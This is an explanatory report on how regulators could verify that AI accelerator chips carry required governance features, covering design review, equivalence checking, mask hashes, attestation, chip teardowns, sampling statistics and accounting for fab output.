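Simulation can't cover every case. Two 32-bit inputs have 2⁶⁴ possible combinations, and trying them all at a billion tests per second would take about 585 years. Formal verification avoids this by analysing whole sets of states at once. The examiner writes a property, such as "if a cluster's licence allowance is zero, the cluster produces no new results", and the software tries to prove that it holds in every state the chip can reach after power-on. If it doesn't hold, the software can produce a sequence of inputs that violates the property.

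A completed proof is much stronger evidence than passed tests, and it can expose faulty features that simulation would miss. But it covers only the properties that someone thought to write, and it depends on assumptions about how the chip starts up and which settings are on. If a fuse or a firmware setting can turn the licence circuit off, the examiner has to prove the property for every setting, or approve only certain settings and have someone check them on the finished chips.

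Writing good properties takes a lot of expert time. According to *LLM for SoC Security* (2023), verification as a whole takes over 70% of the resources and time in chip design. *ATLAS* (2026) describes manual security assessment as no longer feasible for complex chips, and uses a language model to draft properties from the specification and source code. This could help an examiner with a large backlog. Hasan and colleagues warn that such drafts must still be checked with simulation and formal tools, and those tools would not reveal that the model had left out an important property.

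To show that the feature controls the chip, the examiner could treat the netlist as a map, remove every connection that the licence circuit can block, and check that no route remains from memory through the arithmetic units and back. This check needs far less computing power than a full proof because it ignores what the gates do. The examiner would also have to prove that the licence circuit blocks those connections when it should.

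In the example, the search might find that 120 clusters depend on the licence circuit and 8 do not. The circuit would then be present and correct but would not control a sixteenth of the chip's computing power. Even if the designer has an innocent explanation, such as a debugging route that somebody forgot to remove, the examiner should refuse approval until the designer fixes the flaw.

### From logic to layout

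So far, the examiner has checked only source code and a netlist. The foundry will manufacture the layout, which could contain a different circuit. The designer may not have produced the layout itself. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) notes that design companies under time pressure sometimes outsource this step and receive a finished file from a service firm.

Equivalence checking deals with this by asking whether two versions of a circuit always behave alike. Suppose that, in the source code, a cluster may run if its licence has a valid signature (v) and has not expired (x is 1 if it has):

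run = v AND (NOT x)

Design software might build this from different gates:

run = NOT ((NOT v) OR x)

The checker looks for an input that gives different results. Here there is none, so the two versions are equivalent. If the layout contained only "run = v", the checker would find a difference when v and x are both 1, which is when the chip would accept an expired licence. In a real chip, the checker also has to pair up the registers (small circuits that each store a bit) in the two versions and compare the logic that feeds each pair.

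Engineers normally check a design in stages, comparing the source code with the first netlist, that netlist with the one after placement and wiring, and the final netlist with the layout. The software often needs a file of hints to match registers between the two versions being compared. This process works well inside one company, but an outside examiner would have to verify many intermediate files.

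In *Assured Trust Through RTL to GDS Formal Equivalence*, a 2015 poster from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, Mannos, Michnovicz and colleagues extracted a netlist from the layout or mask data and compared it directly with the source code, so that a separate verification team would not have to trust anything in between. They tested three equivalence checkers on four designs. One checker verified all four, another verified one, and the third verified none. For three of the designs, the researchers only simulated the extraction, by obscuring an existing netlist.

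The largest design had 8,627 registers and used a 350 nm process. A modern AI accelerator is many thousands of times larger. Companies do run equivalence checks on chips that big, but they split each chip into known blocks and use hints from their own design software. An examiner could accept that method for most of the chip and run the independent check only on the licence circuit and everything connected to it.

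A successful check proves that the layout has the same logic as the source code. The check would therefore catch a feature that someone removed or disconnected after the logic review, but it would miss a fault present in both versions. It also provides little evidence about behaviour that depends on the physics of the circuit. For example, a licence circuit may need a random number generator driven by electrical noise, and a netlist doesn't show whether the noise is random enough.

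### Hashes and photomasks

A cryptographic hash can help ensure that the foundry makes the layout the examiner approved and no other. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and with the common SHA-256 standard, nobody knows a practical way to create two different files with the same hash. The examiner would sign the hash of the approved layout. The foundry would compute the hash of the file it was about to use and refuse to make masks if the two differed. *Silicon Provenance*, from the chip industry's trade association, SEMI, describes a broader version in which hashes and digital signatures link the design files to manufacturing records and the finished silicon.

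A matching hash proves only that two files are identical. The hash would still match if the examiner had approved a faulty feature by mistake.

GDSII files contain timestamps, so exporting the same shapes on a different day can change the file's hash. The examiner and the foundry would need to agree on a standard form of the file. Foundries also add shapes to a design after they receive it, such as filler that keeps the wafer flat. Some owners of licensed blocks give the detailed layout only to the foundry, which inserts it at the end. The examiner would therefore need to approve the complete file after the foundry has assembled it, and a hash of the designer's original submission would not be enough.

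Comparing the masks with the approved file is harder, because the shapes on the masks are altered to correct for the optics. The examiner could apply the same correction to the approved file and compare the result with the mask data. Alternatively, software could simulate what each mask would print and compare that with the approved file. Mask makers already check finished masks for defects by comparing images of them with the mask data, which means much of the equipment exists. The main change would be to use reference data derived from the examiner's approved file.

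This comparison would show that the plates carry the approved pattern, down to the smallest difference the inspection tool can resolve. It wouldn't show whether the foundry then uses those plates or a second set that the inspector doesn't know about. It also can't cover firmware, fuse settings or secret keys.

### When a metal layer changes

Most chip designs change after they are first sent to the fab. Siemens, which sells design software, reports that the overwhelming majority of respondents in its 2026 study needed to have several versions of a chip manufactured before production. An approval that covered only the first version would therefore usually not cover the one that goes into production.

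Suppose the first samples of the hypothetical accelerator have a memory fault, and the engineers fix it by rerouting some wires on the fourth metal layer. They can reuse the expensive plates for the transistors and order only two new ones, for that metal layer and for the vertical connections below it. Wires on that layer may also connect the licence circuit to the clusters, so even a change this small could disable the feature.

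The revised layout has a new hash, so the foundry can't make the new plates under the old approval. The examiner overlays the old and new layouts and lists every shape that differs. If the designer has described the change accurately, all the differences should be on those two layers and relate to the memory fault. The examiner then extracts the netlist again and repeats the equivalence check and the search for routes around the licence circuit. The examiner can keep the formal proofs for the licence circuit if its gates and connections have not changed.

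If a designer revises an approved chip, the examiner could repeat only the checks affected by the change, which would keep the delay tolerable for an honest designer. But a mistake in the first approval could carry over, because nobody would recheck the unchanged parts. If the revision fixed a fault in the licence circuit, the examiner would also have to withdraw the old approval and make sure the foundry stopped using the old photomasks.

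### Are some features easier to verify?

Small circuits with simple rules are much easier to verify than features spread through the hardware and firmware. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes an off-switch with thousands of security blocks. Each block is small, but together they have to control a very large chip, which makes the design an interesting test case for verification.

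Each block keeps a usage allowance that starts at zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, who signs a licence for that number. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its allowance. It subtracts one for every operation, and when the allowance reaches zero, it stops the essential logic it controls. An examiner could turn these rules into formal properties almost word for word. A block has roughly 9,000 gates, so it is probably smaller than the largest design in the Sandia tests.

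Petrie also wires the public key for checking licences directly into the circuit, so an examiner can see it in the layout and confirm that it is the authoriser's. In the main design, the block holds no secret key, so showing the layout to an examiner doesn't reveal anything that could unlock the chip.

The difficulty is showing that the blocks control everything that matters. To stop someone running work on parts of the chip that no block controls, Petrie proposes a layout audit to confirm that every computing and data route passes through several blocks. The audit must cover the whole accelerator, because a route could bypass the blocks even if 10,000 of them were verified to be perfect.

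Some of Petrie's security measures would make the examiner's job harder. He admits that random number generators can be difficult to verify, and suggests adding blocks that don't need them. But those blocks rely on memory written after manufacture, so the examiner can't learn its contents from the layout. He also recommends using several block designs, and perhaps several layouts of the main one, so that a single flaw doesn't defeat them all. Each version would need its own proofs and comparisons.

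The off-switch is designed mainly to resist a secret, non-state project with around $1 billion that wants to unlock 10,000 or more chips. The more ambitious version of the threat model also includes states that may have taken part in designing or making the chip. The defense against those states relies on auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of finished chips, so the off-switch can't replace design checks.

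The main alternative is one separate "guarantee processor" that monitors everything going in and out of the AI chip. Ansari considers this easier to protect physically than thousands of scattered blocks, but it creates a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would reduce performance. A separate processor looks easier to examine because there would be only one boundary to check. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests locking production machines so that they can make only the approved guarantee processor, imaging the chips in detail, and giving security researchers random samples to attack. These measures are more realistic for one small chip that rarely changes than for accelerators that companies redesign every year or two.

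Ansari's cheapest option is to reuse the performance counters already in chips such as the H100. An examiner would learn very little from the layout because, although the counters are present, engineers designed them for debugging and firmware can access them.

### Whether to rely on the chip at all

In the Oxford paper *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) are fairly optimistic about making chips verifiable. Their threat model runs from design through manufacturing and concentrates on the most damaging attacks. They conclude that no single countermeasure gives enough protection, so they want several overlapping ones, with the strictest checks for the most critical chips. They also want neutral verification authorities and ways of sharing data without exposing company secrets, so that even rival states could rely on the results.

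The steps above support the case for overlapping checks. An examiner could use a hash to catch a swapped file and a formal proof to catch a bad design, but neither check alone would catch both problems.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are more wary of depending on the chip. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, they describe six layers of verification for large-scale AI, only one of which uses features built into AI chips. They think that layer offers the clearest view of what a chip is doing and could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But it has "severe security challenges", including suppliers that one side doesn't trust, and states might have to replace insecure chips they already own. Their list of research problems includes checking whether a scanned chip layout matches its source code. The problem is easier for an examiner who has the layout file, but the examiner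 then has to trust that the foundry used that file.

Two of their other layers use separate devices: taps that intercept data travelling between chips, and sensors that measure properties such as power use. States could add some versions of these devices to existing chips and choose designs that both sides have vetted. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every data cable between a computing cluster and the outside world. The taps would record hashes of the traffic, and an auditor could later demand the original data and check it against the hashes. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also aims to use existing AI hardware and, in principle, off-the-shelf parts. Inspectors would guard the site and check the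 wiring but would not need to examine the silicon in depth.

Separate devices have an advantage if the main aim is to verify what happens in a known data centre. States could use the chips they already have, and a designer would gain nothing by leaving out a governance feature, because the system wouldn't depend on one. However, Baker and colleagues expect both the on-chip and off-chip layers to be open to evasion until there is much more research. The strongest taps would also need redesigned hardware next to the chip.

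Separate devices also don't help with chips in data centres that inspectors don't know exist. An on-chip licence would stay with the chip wherever it went, if the designer had included it and it worked. A regulator worried mainly about stolen or diverted chips therefore has more reason to insist on built-in features, and to pay for the design checks they require, than one who only wants to monitor declared data centres.

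### Traces of a design that nobody submitted

All these checks depend on a company submitting its design to an examiner. A company that plans to use an undeclared fab would probably not do so, but it would still find it hard to design an advanced chip without involving other companies. The UK government's Council for Science and Technology (CST) estimates that designing a leading-edge chip costs about $50–100 million, part of which goes on specialised software.

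Vendors of chip-design software know who has bought licences and often what for. A company new to chip design that suddenly needs hundreds of licences for an advanced node is probably working on a large chip. But the vendor may not know what kind of chip it is, and a phone processor needs many of the same tools. Software that was copied or developed in-house would leave no sales record.

Sellers of licensed circuit blocks learn more about a planned chip. A designer who buys a circuit for connecting a chip to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) usually has to tell the seller which manufacturing process the chip will use, and few products other than AI accelerators and similar high-performance chips need such a circuit. The purchase could come a year or more before tape-out, when the finished design is sent to the fab. Outside layout firms may learn even more, since they may produce the final design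 file.

Mask orders come later but show that someone intends to manufacture the chip. An outside mask maker can see the die size and the number of layers, and the data it receives contain the whole pattern. But many leading foundries make their most advanced masks themselves, and an undeclared fab with its own mask shop would not need to order them from outside. In that case, purchases of mask-making equipment would be a better lead.

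These records could show that an advanced design exists, but not that it lacks a governance feature. A regulator could then compare the design with the list of submitted designs. Someone would have to bring the records together because, as SEMI points out, no single company can see the whole supply chain. A company that had licensed an HBM connection for a 5 nm chip two years earlier and never submitted a design would be worth contacting, although the project may simply have failed, as many chip projects do.

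### Who should do the checking

The foundry is well placed to check a design in some ways, because it already has the layout and understands its own process better than anyone. But it normally doesn't receive the customer's source code, and some contracts bar it from analysing the design. It also has an incentive to approve the design, because it wants the order. If it colluded with the designer, the two would control the design, the check and the manufacture.

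| Reviewer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry | Has the full layout and the process data | Depends on the customer's business and rarely sees the source code |
| Mask maker | Sees the pattern that goes onto the plates | Can't easily tell what the circuits are for, and may belong to the foundry |
| State body | Can demand files and punish false statements | Foreign companies may fear that it will pass on their secrets |
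| Neutral laboratory | Could be acceptable to rival states | Would need access, scarce experts and legal authority |

State review has a precedent in US defence procurement. A presentation from NDIA (2017), a defence industry association, quotes the rule that chips customised for military use must come from trusted suppliers, using processes accredited by the Defense Microelectronics Activity, a government body. The National Security Agency has added three levels of assurance. According to its *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*, the level depends on how badly the country would suffer if the system containing the chip failed or someone subverted it, and on how critical the chip is to that system. Regulators could similarly reserve the most expensive checks for the most powerful AI chips.

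In August 2026, the agency published its first set of best practices for custom chips under this system. A companion catalogue describes 18 categories of threat, including design software and licensed blocks, according to IC News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. But the guidance would need a lot of work to suit AI chips. Rambus, which sells security technology for chips, says the guidance deals mainly with single-die packages and leaves out firmware. Both gaps matter because AI accelerators have stacks of HBM and firmware-based governance features. The guidance also serves the military, a customer trying to get the chip it asked for, whereas a designer trying to evade a rule has no such interest in helping the examiner.

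A sensible arrangement would be for a state body or neutral laboratory to examine the source code and layout and sign the hash. The foundry would only have to check that hash before making masks, so it wouldn't need to understand the licence circuit or see the source code. This would stop a dishonest designer who uses an honest foundry, but not a designer and a foundry working together. A regulator who suspected that would have to examine the masks or the finished chips.

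Trade secrecy might be the hardest part to negotiate. The source code for a leading accelerator is very valuable, the foundry protects its process data, and the owners of licensed blocks may forbid the designer to share them. Examiners could work on isolated computers at the designer's premises and leave with only the hash and the results. A state with no examiner present would then have to trust them, which is the problem Flashbots raises about any third-party check. Each side could instead choose a laboratory, and the two could run the same tests separately on the same file. If their hashes and results agreed, neither government would have to rely on the other's laboratory, but the designer would have to show its source code to both.

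## Examining finished chips

If a designer and a foundry collude to mislead a regulator, or a chip comes from an undeclared fab, the finished chip may be the best evidence an inspector can get. The inspector will want to know who made it and whether it matches an approved design. Some checks leave the chip working and are cheap enough to run on every processor in a data centre, but most of them rely on data supplied by the chip itself. A laboratory generally has to destroy the chip to examine its circuits directly.

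### Identifiers and certified keys

The quickest check is to read the chip's ECID and look it up in a register of chips from declared fabs. If the number isn't there, the chip may have come from an undeclared fab, although a clerical error would look the same. If the number is registered to a chip in another data centre, at least one of the two chips probably has a false number. A match is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because an ECID is only data and a second chip can hold the same value.

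A physical fingerprint is harder to copy. Even chips from the same masks differ slightly, because the fab can't fully control every transistor and wire. A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a small circuit that turns these differences into a number. In *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, Bellemare (2024) favours PUFs as a source of secret keys because the manufacturer can't predict or choose the result. Commercial devices already use PUFs this way, though Bellemare wants more research on how well they resist attack. A PUF could show that a chip is the same one the factory registered, but it would give no information about the rest of the die.

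For attestation, the inspector sends the chip a random number, and the chip uses its secret key to sign that number and its firmware report. The inspector checks the signature against a certificate in which the maker or a regulator vouches for the key. The random number is new each time, so replaying an old answer won't work.

A chip from an undeclared fab should fail this check, since nobody would have certified its key. But a chip from a legitimate maker could pass even if it lacked a required safety feature. A valid signature doesn't test whether the design is secure, whether the manufacturer followed it, or whether anyone learned the secret key during manufacture. Bellemare lists these among six things that users of today's secure processors have to take on trust.

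How much a certificate proves therefore depends on the checks behind it. A valid answer would be decent evidence of compliance if a regulator certified keys only for chips with an approved layout and its staff supervised the loading of the keys. If the chipmaker issued the certificates without a regulator's involvement, a valid answer would show little more than that the chipmaker recognised the chip as its own.

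### A rule that data centres run only certified chips

Attestation would be more effective if the law allowed data centres to run only certified chips. Using an unregistered chip could then expose it, even if no regulator had noticed its manufacture. This is useful because an evader gains little from an AI chip until it is running, and it may run for years.

The rule is only a proposal. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of inspection that could support it. Inspectors at data centres would check whether the hardware complied with an agreement. Inspectors at fabs would check how many chips each fab made and whether the chips met the agreed hardware rules. Both require the host country's permission.

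Suppose inspectors visit a data centre with 20,000 accelerators, and 19,600 of them return valid answers. The other 400 might be faulty, switched off or uncertified, so the inspectors would have to find and test each one. They would also have to count the processors in the racks, because a list of valid answers omits any chip that never replied.

Older chips would be a problem in the first years. Operators already own large numbers of accelerators that no regulator has certified, and the rule would have to register or exempt them. Registration would be slow but would give inspectors a baseline. An exemption would make it harder to tell an old, lawful chip from a new, illicit one.

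The rule also has no effect in a data centre that inspectors don't know about. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for such sites by signs such as heat, power use and purchases. Anyone with an undeclared fab would then have the considerable extra burden of hiding a data centre, though a state that could hide a fab might also be able to do that.

### Functional tests and X-rays

Functional tests show what a chip does when it runs. For the hypothetical accelerator with 128 compute clusters and offline licensing, an inspector would let the licence run out and then send work to every cluster. If eight clusters kept computing, the licence feature would be incomplete, even if the chip had a valid certificate. The inspector could also time a large calculation to estimate the chip's speed, but this would give only a minimum for its TPP, because firmware might be limiting the chip's performance.

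These tests are good at detecting a missing or disabled feature. They are much worse at detecting a hidden function that stays dormant until it receives a particular signal, because the inspector would have to send that signal by chance.

An X-ray image of the package can show how many dies and HBM stacks are inside, which would be enough to catch a package with two large dies when the paperwork describes one. Finer details are hard to image, even at the package level. *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology* (2026) examines CoWoS, the TSMC packaging method common in AI chips. It reports that X-ray inspection could not adequately resolve the thin wiring in the interposer, the layer that connects the processor to its memory. Large solder bumps also tend to distort the image around them.

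Transistors are smaller still. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) cites laboratory X-ray instruments that reached a resolution of 100 to 150 nm on chips, but only after destructive sample preparation. On a recent phone processor from SMIC, China's largest foundry, the most tightly packed wires are 32.5 nm apart, center to center.

Engineers could instead put sensors on the chip. *ChipletQuake* (2025) proposes digital circuits that measure how the chip's power network responds at a range of frequencies. A change to a chiplet (one of several small dies in a package) or to the interposer that connects the chiplets alters the response. An inspector wouldn't have to open the package, but would need trustworthy sensors and a trustworthy reference measurement.

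Far sharper X-ray images are possible at a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays. A team at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland reached a resolution of 4 nm in 2024, up from its 2017 record of 15 nm, according to EPFL's *X-ray world record*. The team used ptychography, in which the sample moves through the beam in small, overlapping steps and software combines the scattered X-rays recorded at each step into a three-dimensional image. To limit blur from the wobbling beam, the researchers took many short exposures and grouped those in which the beam was in the same place. *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography* reports that the sample came from a commercial 7 nm chip, so the method works on fairly modern chips.

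This imaging method is far too slow for a whole AI chip. The team first had to cut out a sample less than 5 micrometres across. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that collecting the data took 40 hours, which a synchrotron upgrade could in theory reduce to one. An 814 mm² H100 die has the area of about 41 million such samples, so scanning them one by one would take roughly 190,000 years at 40 hours each, or 4,700 years at one hour each.

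Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025) write in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* that X-ray methods are too slow for large-scale chip inspection. They are developing faster scans that exploit the regular structure of chips. For now, ptychography is more useful for examining one suspicious spot that another method has found.

### Taking a chip apart

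Checking the circuits across a large area means removing the chip's layers and photographing them. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) describe the usual process in *SoK*, a survey of 187 papers on recovering circuits from hardware.

The laboratory first opens the package. Acid dissolves the plastic of most ordinary packages, and a milling machine can remove the metal lid that covers some packages with several dies. Technicians often cut straight through one chip, destroying it, to learn the material and thickness of each layer. They need this information to remove the layers cleanly from the next chip.

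Examiners then strip the chip's layers with chemicals, polishing or an ion beam. They have to keep the surface flat and stop at the right depth. If they stop too early, residue hides part of the circuit, and if they go too far, they damage the layer below.

A scanning electron microscope photographs each exposed layer. Its field of view is tiny, so it takes thousands of overlapping pictures, which software stitches into one image of the layer. The software then aligns the images of all the layers and marks the wires, the transistor gates and the vertical connections between layers.

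Without the layout file, analysts have to reconstruct the netlist from these images and then work out what the circuits do. An inspector with an approved layout file has an easier job, because the software only has to check whether each part of the image matches it. Mistakes still happen at every stage, and Karadağ and colleagues note that perfect results require several samples of the same chip.

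### A trial with planted changes

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this kind of comparison on four real chips as a way to find hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes made to a chip before it reaches the customer. The red team couldn't alter the circuits of the finished chips, so it altered the design files instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. The blue team had to find the differences without knowing what or where they were.

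The ten changes per chip involved standard cells, the small blocks of transistors that perform simple logical operations. In four, the chip had a working cell where the altered file showed only filler. In the other six, the chip had a different type of cell from the one in the file. Altogether, the blue team had to find 40 changed cells among 3.4 million.

The researchers removed silicon from the back of each chip until they reached the cells, which are in the lowest layers, and photographed them with an electron microscope. Software aligned the pictures with the layout, checked for cells in places that should have held filler, and compared the remaining cells with a reference picture of their type.

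| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined | 2.089 mm² | 1.848 mm² | 1.052 mm² | 0.962 mm² |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Imaging time | about 34 hours | about 23 hours | about 53 hours | about 36 hours |

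The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. It also raised 517 false alarms, which is few enough for people to review by eye. Dust or debris caused 161 of them. On the 28 nm chip, a single hair could hide a whole row of cells, so the researchers expect a clean room and a microscope designed for chips to improve the results.

Better software could have prevented some of the misses. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same pictures in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, averaging many examples of each cell type and comparing the positions of the vertical connections. Their method missed none of the planted changes and reduced false alarms on three of the four chips. But some cells with different functions still looked the same, most often at 28 nm, and the researchers recommend that designers of high-security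 chips avoid such cells. An examiner could require this before approving a layout.

A missing licence circuit would be a much larger difference than one swapped cell, so the trial is encouraging for an inspector checking whether a required circuit is present. However, the blue team photographed only the lowest layers. If someone had disconnected the licence circuit in the metal wiring above, the cells would still look normal, so an inspector would have to photograph the metal layers too.

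### What remains unproven for AI chips

The smallest process in the trial was 28 nm, several generations older than the H100's. Most published work has the same limitation. In their survey, Karadağ and colleagues found only four papers on chips at 22 nm or below and none on gate-all-around transistors, the design that leading manufacturers have begun to use. They warn that this lag in research prevents proper verification of current chips.

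Government and commercial laboratories are probably ahead of the published research. Their unpublished methods would be of little help with an international agreement, because a country accused of cheating would want to check the method. Even the published work is hard to check. Karadağ and colleagues examined all 30 sets of data or software released with the papers and could reproduce the key results for only seven.

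The size of the die is also a problem. At the blue team's speed on the 28 nm chip, photographing one layer of an H100 die would take about 30,000 hours, or three and a half years on one microscope. A full scan would take even longer, because the H100's smaller features need sharper pictures and the die has many layers. Using several microscopes would shorten this, but the equipment for preparing and imaging chips already costs millions of dollars.

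An inspector could save time by photographing only the required feature. Petrie's off-switch would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors, or roughly 4 mm² if they were as tightly packed as the rest of the chip. Photographing one layer of that area would take about six days at the blue team's speed. The inspector could confirm from the pictures that the security blocks were present, but not that they controlled the whole chip.

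More cells also mean more false alarms. The blue team had about one for every 4,100 cells at 28 nm, which would be 245,000 per billion. People couldn't review that many pictures by hand, so better software is essential.

Researchers need large collections of labelled pictures to train such software, but chipmakers rarely allow anyone to publish them. In *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation*, Lee, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tried to get around this by using 505 small pictures of a smart-card chip to generate 5,000 artificial pictures with labels. A model trained only on the artificial pictures was better at marking circuit features in real ones than a model trained on 350 real pictures. This is promising, but a smart-card chip is far simpler than an AI accelerator, and software that works on one chip often does badly on another.

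Several laboratories could also train a model together without exchanging their pictures. Lee, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* and found that the model improved as more participants joined. But they also reconstructed some of the private pictures from the updates participants shared. Companies would be reluctant to accept that risk, and rival governments probably more so.

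### Finding out who made a chip

Identifying a chip's manufacturer takes much less imaging than checking its whole design, because a small part of the die can be enough to identify the manufacturing process. Commercial laboratories can therefore identify who made an advanced chip, even though full design checks remain unproven.

The laboratory starts with the markings on the package and the die, which often identify the designer. It then cuts through the die, measures the spacing of the transistors and wires, and analyses the materials in each layer. Foundries buy many of the same machines, but each develops its own combination of dimensions, materials and manufacturing steps, so the laboratory compares its measurements with those from chips of known origin.

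Examining a chip can reveal how it was made even when the manufacturer releases few details, as with Huawei's phone processors. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) examined the processor in the Mate 80 Pro Max phone, after months of speculation about whether it was a 5 nm chip, a 6 nm chip or an improved version of an older one. From the chip's structure and dimensions, TechInsights concluded that SMIC had made it with its N+3 process, a scaled-down version of its 7 nm-class technology. A week later, TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) identified the processor as the Kirin 9030 Pro.

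Further TechInsights reports on the same processor went beyond identifying the foundry. *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (SMIC 7nm N+3) Huawei Mate 80 Series* (2026) mapped the main blocks on the die, which an inspector could roughly compare with a known design. *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (SMIC N+3) Huawei Mate 80 Process Analysis* (2026) examined the transistors, contacts and wiring with two kinds of electron microscope. *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* offers evidence about how SMIC printed the layers and what lithography equipment it used, which could help officials who control exports of that equipment. *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (Huawei Mate 80 Series) Advanced Packaging* (2026) examined the packaging and concluded that the whole device was made in China.

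James (2026), in *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A but lags 38%*, reports that a second laboratory, newly set up by the research firm SemiAnalysis, has since examined the Kirin 9030 as its first teardown. The firm measured 32.5 nm between the centres of the closest wires. That spacing is tighter than on Intel's newer 18A process, but SMIC's transistor density was 38% lower. Judging by wire spacing alone would therefore have overrated SMIC's process.

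Huawei's latest phones will make attribution harder. The company launched the Mate 90 series on 1 October 2026, and the most expensive model has a Kirin 9050 Pro processor with logic circuits stacked in layers. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* describes an early teardown by the reviewer Geekerwan. 24 Chasa's *КМГ*, a Bulgarian news report, gives the chip's density as 238 million transistors per square millimetre, 28% more than the Kirin 9030 Pro. But stacking can raise that figure without improving the underlying process, because two layers of transistors occupy the same area. A laboratory would have to measure each layer separately, and the layers could come from different fabs.

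Examining a chip identifies the process used to make it more reliably than the fab it came from. If a company used the same process at a declared fab and an undeclared one, chips from the two could look almost identical. A chip from a completely new process might match nothing in the laboratory's records, which would be a good reason to investigate but wouldn't reveal its maker. A teardown also doesn't identify the customer. TechInsights could recognise TSMC's work in Huawei's AI processor, but connecting the die to Sophgo's order required TSMC's own records.

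The laboratory also needs a chip to examine. Anyone can buy a Huawei phone, but an AI processor in a guarded data centre may never come up for sale, so inspectors would need the right to take samples.

### How many chips to examine

If every chip in a production run lacks the required safety feature, carefully examining one chip is enough to find the problem. Larger samples matter when only some chips lack it, perhaps because an evader has mixed them with compliant ones.

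Suppose a fraction f of the chips is bad. The chance that a randomly chosen chip is good is 1 − f, and the chance that n randomly chosen chips are all good is (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one bad chip is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips are bad, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one. To raise that chance to 95%, the inspector has to sample 299.

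| Share of chips that are bad | Sample for a 95% chance of finding one | Value of the sample at $30,000 a chip |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $0.9 million |
| 1% | 299 | $9 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $90 million |

The formula assumes that the sample is small compared with the batch. For a batch of only 1,000 chips with 10 bad ones, a sample of about 260 would be enough. Batch size hardly matters for large batches, so a sample of 299 is as informative about a million chips as about 100,000.

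If an inspector checked a sample of 299 chips from a batch of 100,000 and found no bad ones, they could be fairly confident that fewer than 1,000 chips in the batch were bad. But the batch could easily still contain several hundred bad chips, which might be enough for a useful computing cluster.

The calculation also fails if the company chooses the sample, since it could hand over only good chips. The inspector should draw serial numbers at random from a complete list and collect those exact chips, including any already in data centres. A random draw will still miss bad chips that were never on the list.

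The test also has to be free of errors. If a laboratory recognises only 70% of the bad chips it examines, the inspector needs 427 chips instead of 299. If the laboratory wrongly flags 1% of good chips, it has a 95% chance of flagging at least one in a sample of 299 good chips. The laboratory can't repeat the whole examination on a chip it has destroyed, so it should keep all the pictures and check another chip from the same wafer before anyone accuses the maker.

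The $30,000 in the table is an assumed price for a leading accelerator, and the maker's cost would be much lower. Laboratory time is a bigger obstacle than the cost of the chips. At the blue team's speed, one microscope would take about 1,000 years to photograph one layer of each of 299 H100-sized dies.

An inspectorate could instead run attestation on every chip and functional tests on a random 2,995, without destroying any. It could then take apart a few dies, favoring chips that behaved oddly and looking mainly at the required feature. Some of these could be dies that failed at wafer test, which come from the same masks as the working dies and which the fab would otherwise throw away.

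## Accounting for the output of declared fabs

A random sample can't include chips that a fab left off its list. To find those, inspectors would have to work out how many covered chips a declared fab made and compare that number with the fab's report.

No international inspectorate accounts for the output of chip fabs today. Fabs themselves count wafers and dies in great detail to run the plant and bill customers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Six included some tracking of chip production, but only three included fab inspections. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would start monitoring at fabrication and halt AI chip production at any plant where tracking isn't feasible. It would also allow a cap on total annual production, which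 would be hard to enforce without a reliable count.

### Following wafers through the fab

The basic method is for inspectors to account for the wafers at each stage of production. The number that enter a stage should equal the number that leave it, plus those scrapped and those still there. Inspectors would ask the fab to explain any difference.

Suppose a fab finishes 10,000 wafers of chips the size of Nvidia's H100 each month. It might start with 11,000 blank wafers, use 800 to test and adjust its machines, and scrap 200 because of faults partway through production. Inspectors would also want evidence of what happened to these 1,000 wafers, since the fab reports no chips from them.

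Processing takes about three months, so another 30,000 wafers would be in the fab at any time. Fabs usually move wafers in sealed pods of 25, so inspectors would have about 1,200 pods to count or sample. They would also have to follow individual batches because of the delay. Dies tested in April come from wafers started in January, so if inspectors compared totals for the same month, an expanding fab would seem to be losing wafers.

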